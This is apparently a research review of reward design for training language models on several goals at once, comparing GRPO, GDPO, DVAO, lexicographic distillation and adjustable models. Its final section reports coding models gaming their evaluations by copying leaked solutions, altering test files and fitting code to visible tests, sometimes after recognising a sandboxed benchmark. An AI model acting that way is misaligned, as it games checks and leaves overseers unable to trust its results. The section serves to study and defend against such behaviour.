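Even so, a conditioned reward always ranks correctness first between single answers, but not between policies. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, plus a bonus of w if it is short. A policy that gives short answers then has a higher average reward than one that gives long answers whenever its accuracy is more than 1/(1 + w) of the other's. With w = 1, the short-answer policy could lose almost half the correct answers and still have the higher average, and with w = 0.25 it could lose almost a fifth. GRPO and GDPO don't maximise the plain average, so these figures are only a guide, but they show that the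 weight still matters. In the experiments, reducing the weight on the conditioned reward steadily increased the share of long answers, as a designer would expect.

### Two and three rewards for code

Liu and colleagues then trained the same model on 24,000 programming problems. The two-reward version used the share of tests passed and a length reward conditioned on passing all of them. The three-reward version added a reward for code that compiles and runs without errors. These are averages over the paper's four benchmarks:

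| Training | Tests passed | Over-long answers | Programs with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 79.4% | 34.8% |
| GRPO, two rewards | 60.9% | 12.3% | 21.0% |
| GDPO, two rewards | 63.4% | 12.1% | 19.6% |
| GRPO, three rewards | 61.9% | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| GDPO, three rewards | 62.0% | 12.1% | 12.8% |

With two rewards, models trained with GDPO passed more tests than those trained with GRPO, with outputs of about the same length. With three rewards, they passed almost the same number of tests, but GDPO did better on length and errors.

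Under GDPO, adding the third reward, for error-free code, cut the share of programs with errors by 6.8 points but lowered the share of tests passed by 1.4 points. On Taco, one of the four benchmarks, tests passed fell from 48.4% to 45.1%. Liu and colleagues did not make this reward conditional on passing tests, so a program that runs without errors but prints the wrong output still earns it. HERON gives error-free code less influence because it compares error types only when two programs tie on tests. A designer who cares mainly about tests passed could give the error reward only to programs that reach a minimum pass rate, or use it only while the model is still learning to write code that runs.

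### Conflicting evidence on GDPO

Other teams have had much worse results with GDPO. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with separate rewards for accuracy and length. Its average accuracy over five benchmarks was 25.8% before training, 39.0% with summed rewards and 13.4% with GDPO. A larger model averaged 46.3% with summed rewards and 14.7% with GDPO.

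Jiang and colleagues also tested a version that normalises the rewards separately and then takes a weighted sum of the advantages. It reached 38.8%, so separate normalisation alone doesn't explain the collapse. They describe GDPO as differing from this version mainly in the rescaling across the batch, so that step, or its interaction with their settings, may have caused the collapse. By contrast, Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without the rescaling.

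DVAO, the paper's own method, reached 42.2% and kept 99.9% of answers within the length limit. It gives more weight to rewards that vary more within a group by multiplying each normalised reward by its standard deviation, which undoes the normalisation. The advantage is then the summed reward minus its average, divided by a weighted sum of the standard deviations. Two answers with the same total therefore get the same advantage, as in GRPO. In the two-answer example, earning one reward and earning both again give identical advantages. DVAO did best in these tests without restoring the distinctions that GDPO was designed to preserve, which suggests that the size of the updates mattered more than those distinctions here.

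A designer should therefore compare GDPO with a plain sum before relying on it. The evidence for conditioning is stronger, because conditioning raised AIME accuracy with both algorithms in Liu and colleagues' tests.

### Lexicographic distillation

Another way to put correctness first is to train a separate model for each goal and let the ranking decide which one to learn from. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, call their version LMOPD. *Distillation* trains a student model to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next token. In LMOPD the teachers are specialists, each trained for one or more of the goals, and the process has four steps:

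1. The student writes eight answers to each problem.
2. A program checks each answer against the goals in order, such as correctness, then quality of reasoning, then conciseness.
3. The first goal that the answer fails determines which specialist corrects it. A wrong answer always goes to the specialist in correctness, however short it is. An answer that meets every goal needs no correction.
4. If a lower-priority specialist's correction pulls against a higher-priority specialist, the algorithm removes the opposing part, much as lexicographic algorithms outside language models do with gradients.

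For goals such as conciseness that have no natural pass mark, an answer fails if it scores below the average of its group.

Jang and colleagues tested this on a model with about 30 billion parameters, using three sets of competition problems. The last column gives the share of the conciseness specialist's improvement that each model kept:

| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning quality (0 to 1) | Conciseness gain kept |
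|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1% | 0.719 | 0% |
| GDPO, equal weights | 55.9% | 0.640 | 356% |
| GDPO, correctness weighted 25 to 1 | 70.0% | 0.717 | 91% |
| Rewards conditioned on correctness | 73.4% | 0.739 | 49% |
| Specialists merged, 2 to 1 for correctness | 73.5% | 0.762 | 44% |
| LMOPD | 74.5% | 0.772 | 47% |

GDPO with equal weights cut the average answer from 16,300 tokens to 6,200 and lowered accuracy by 15 points. A weight of 5 to 1 still left accuracy at 60.7%. Almost any two answers differ slightly in their conciseness scores, but they often have the same correctness score, so conciseness probably dominated the updates after normalisation.

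LMOPD did best on the top two goals, but it was only 1.1 points more accurate than conditioned rewards. Jang and colleagues mostly report the share of each specialist's gain that a model keeps, which makes the gap look larger (103% against 70%) because the specialist was only 3.3 points more accurate than the starting model. Three LMOPD runs kept between 89% and 120% of that gain. The specialist in correctness and reasoning achieved 39% of the conciseness gain without being trained for brevity, so LMOPD added only 8 points to what its main teacher already had. LMOPD also needs the specialists, each of which took 300 training steps.

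With four specialists and five goals, LMOPD kept 91% of the accuracy gain, compared with 57% for the next-best method. Without step 4 it kept only 54%, and when the algorithm assigned specialists at random, accuracy fell below the starting model's. However, scores for the lower goals of checking the work and reasoning efficiently ended slightly below the starting model's. A specialist low on the list corrects an answer only if the answer has met every higher goal, so it may have very few to correct. Jang and colleagues call this starvation, and suggest giving each specialist a minimum share of the answers or relaxing the order.

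### Rewards that claim to put correctness first

Niu and colleagues rank the answers within a group instead of training specialists. Correct answers rank above wrong ones, then shorter answers rank above longer ones in bands of 2,048 tokens, and a trained ranking model orders the answers within each band. An answer's reward is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, plus a bonus of at most 0.1 for its rank, so no wrong answer can score above a correct one. Another rule almost eliminates the penalty for a correct answer that ranks low in a strong group.

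On an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised average mathematics accuracy from 62.9% with GRPO to 65.9% and cut the average answer from 6,567 tokens to 5,025. The ranking model supplied information that GRPO didn't have, so the order of the signals can't account for all of the improvement. In a test on a smaller model, removing the length bands changed accuracy by only 0.1 points and made answers about 5% longer.

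Other hand-written rewards don't rank outputs in the intended order. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to write research proposals, using a checklist of five primary items, such as feasibility, and four secondary ones, such as length. If a proposal meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, the reward counts all the items it meets. A proposal that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones therefore scores 7, while a perfect proposal scores 5. A reward of five points per primary item and one per secondary item would keep the intended order, because all four secondary items together would be worth less than one primary item.

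*Lucy* (Dao, Vu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to search the web. Its first-stage reward is 0 for a wrong answer, whatever the answer's other merits. For a correct answer it is log(1.001 + b), where b is a score for good behaviour that is set to −0.5 if the model's formatting tags are invalid. A correct answer with a broken tag therefore receives −0.69, which is worse than a wrong answer. The second stage removes this problem by giving 1 for a correct, properly formatted answer and 0 for anything else.

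A designer can easily find both inversions before training by listing every combination of results, computing the reward for each, and checking that the order by reward matches the intended ranking. *EvoIdeator*'s checklist has only 30 combinations of primary and secondary counts.

### Models that users can adjust

A fixed ranking works less well for goals that users prioritize differently. A student may want every step of a solution, while a company that pays by the token may want only the result. The simplest way to offer a choice is to train one model for each trade-off, but this is expensive for large models.

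*Rewarded Soups*, a 2023 method, avoids most of the training by averaging the parameters of models that specialise in different goals. Changing the proportions gives a different trade-off with almost no extra computation. In Jang and colleagues' test, weighting correctness twice as heavily as conciseness, instead of equally, raised accuracy from 73.1% to 73.5% but reduced the share of the conciseness gain that was kept from 67% to 44%. A user could pick either model, or one in between.

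Averaging specialists may miss good balanced policies, so Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, add components for particular combinations of goals. Their method, HoE, compresses each specialist into a small add-on and merges some of these into new add-ons for mixed goals. It then trains small routers that choose among the add-ons for each input. A user enters a weight for each goal, and the system combines the components closest to those weights. The routers are trained to improve whichever goal scores worst relative to a reference point, instead of maximising a weighted sum, so they can in principle reach policies like B in the four-policy example.

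Li and colleagues tested HoE on 16 goals, including mathematics, code and the length of reasoning, with 200 weightings of those goals. Training a model for each weighting would produce 200 models, while HoE stores one. They report better frontiers than earlier methods on pairs of goals. They also describe HoE as needing no model training, but its routers need training, and it requires an already trained specialist for each goal.

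*One Model for All* (2026) trains a single model, in one run, to respond to the user's preferences, such as the balance between helpfulness and conciseness. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) makes the reward model adjustable through example judgements that users supply, some favouring an answer and others a refusal. As the share favouring an answer rises from 0 to 100%, the reward model gets better at recognising when a model should respond and worse at recognising when it should refuse. The examples adjust only the reward model, so a designer still has to train a policy on its scores or use them to select among answers.

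### Correctness first, then a frontier

The two approaches combine well when people agree about correctness but differ about everything else. One option is to build a frontier and then choose from it according to how much accuracy the user will give up. In the AIME table, only two of the five results are undominated. One has 57.7% accuracy with 12.3% of answers over the length limit, and the other has 53.1% accuracy with 0.2% over the limit. A user who accepts a loss of at most 2 points of accuracy would choose the first model, and one who accepts 5 points would choose the second.

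The other option is to build correctness into the reward and vary only the lesser goals. For code, the reward could be

reward = 1 + w₁ × short + w₂ × fast + w₃ × readable, if the program passes every test, and 0 otherwise

where each lesser signal runs from 0 to 1. A designer could train one model for each setting of the three weights, or a single model that takes the weights as input. The weights should add up to a small number, because together they determine how much correctness training may sacrifice. If they add up to 0.1, the lesser goals can justify losing at most about 9% of the correct programs (1 − 1/1.1), by the same calculation as for brevity.

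Liu and colleagues came close to making only the lesser goals adjustable. When they varied the weight on their conditioned length reward, length changed steadily. However, they varied only one lesser goal and trained a separate model for each weight. HoE is adjustable across many goals, but it treats correctness as one more goal to trade off against the others. A model that is adjustable only in its lesser goals would need both HoE's adjustability and a conditioned reward like the one Liu and colleagues used.

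As long as few programs pass every test, the designer also needs to give partial credit for the share of tests passed or use HERON's second and third signals.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

Putting test results first works only if passing the tests means the program is correct. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that tests show whether a code change passes, but not whether the model produced it legitimately. A model may find a copy of the official solution, alter the tests or write code that handles only the test cases it can see.

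*Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models earned rewards by copying existing solutions left in their working environment, during both training and evaluations. Its developers removed the leaked material and protected the test files.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) studied what models do when no solution is available. He gave recent coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, in a sealed environment from which he had removed later versions of the code. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Models rarely did this on easy problems. Sometimes a model recognised that it was in a sandboxed benchmark and still kept looking.

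Gui argues that models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked the answers. That is plausible, and *Maco-RL* shows that such leaks exist, but he did not train models with and without leaks to test the claim. His count also depends on judging the purpose of a model's actions, because some that he includes, such as listing installed software, have ordinary uses.

Ranking the signals makes a flaw in the top one more harmful. If a program written only for the visible tests passes all of them and an honest attempt passes 80%, HERON ranks the first program higher without comparing the other signals, unless the margin is wider than the gap. Conditioned rewards can make this worse, because a copied solution may also be short and quick to produce, and so earn every bonus. A Pareto frontier does not help either, because the dishonest policy's results would dominate those of honest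 policies and remove them from the set.

The remedy is to improve the top signal. Designers can keep some tests hidden from the model, restore the test files before scoring and remove leaked solutions. *The Verification Horizon* warns that a cleaner environment is not enough, because some shortcuts depend on how the model looks for information while it works. Designers can therefore rank a check of the model's conduct above the test results, so that a run that copied its answer earns no reward. This check can also make mistakes, and because it overrides every signal below it, people should review a sample of its verdicts, including passes.
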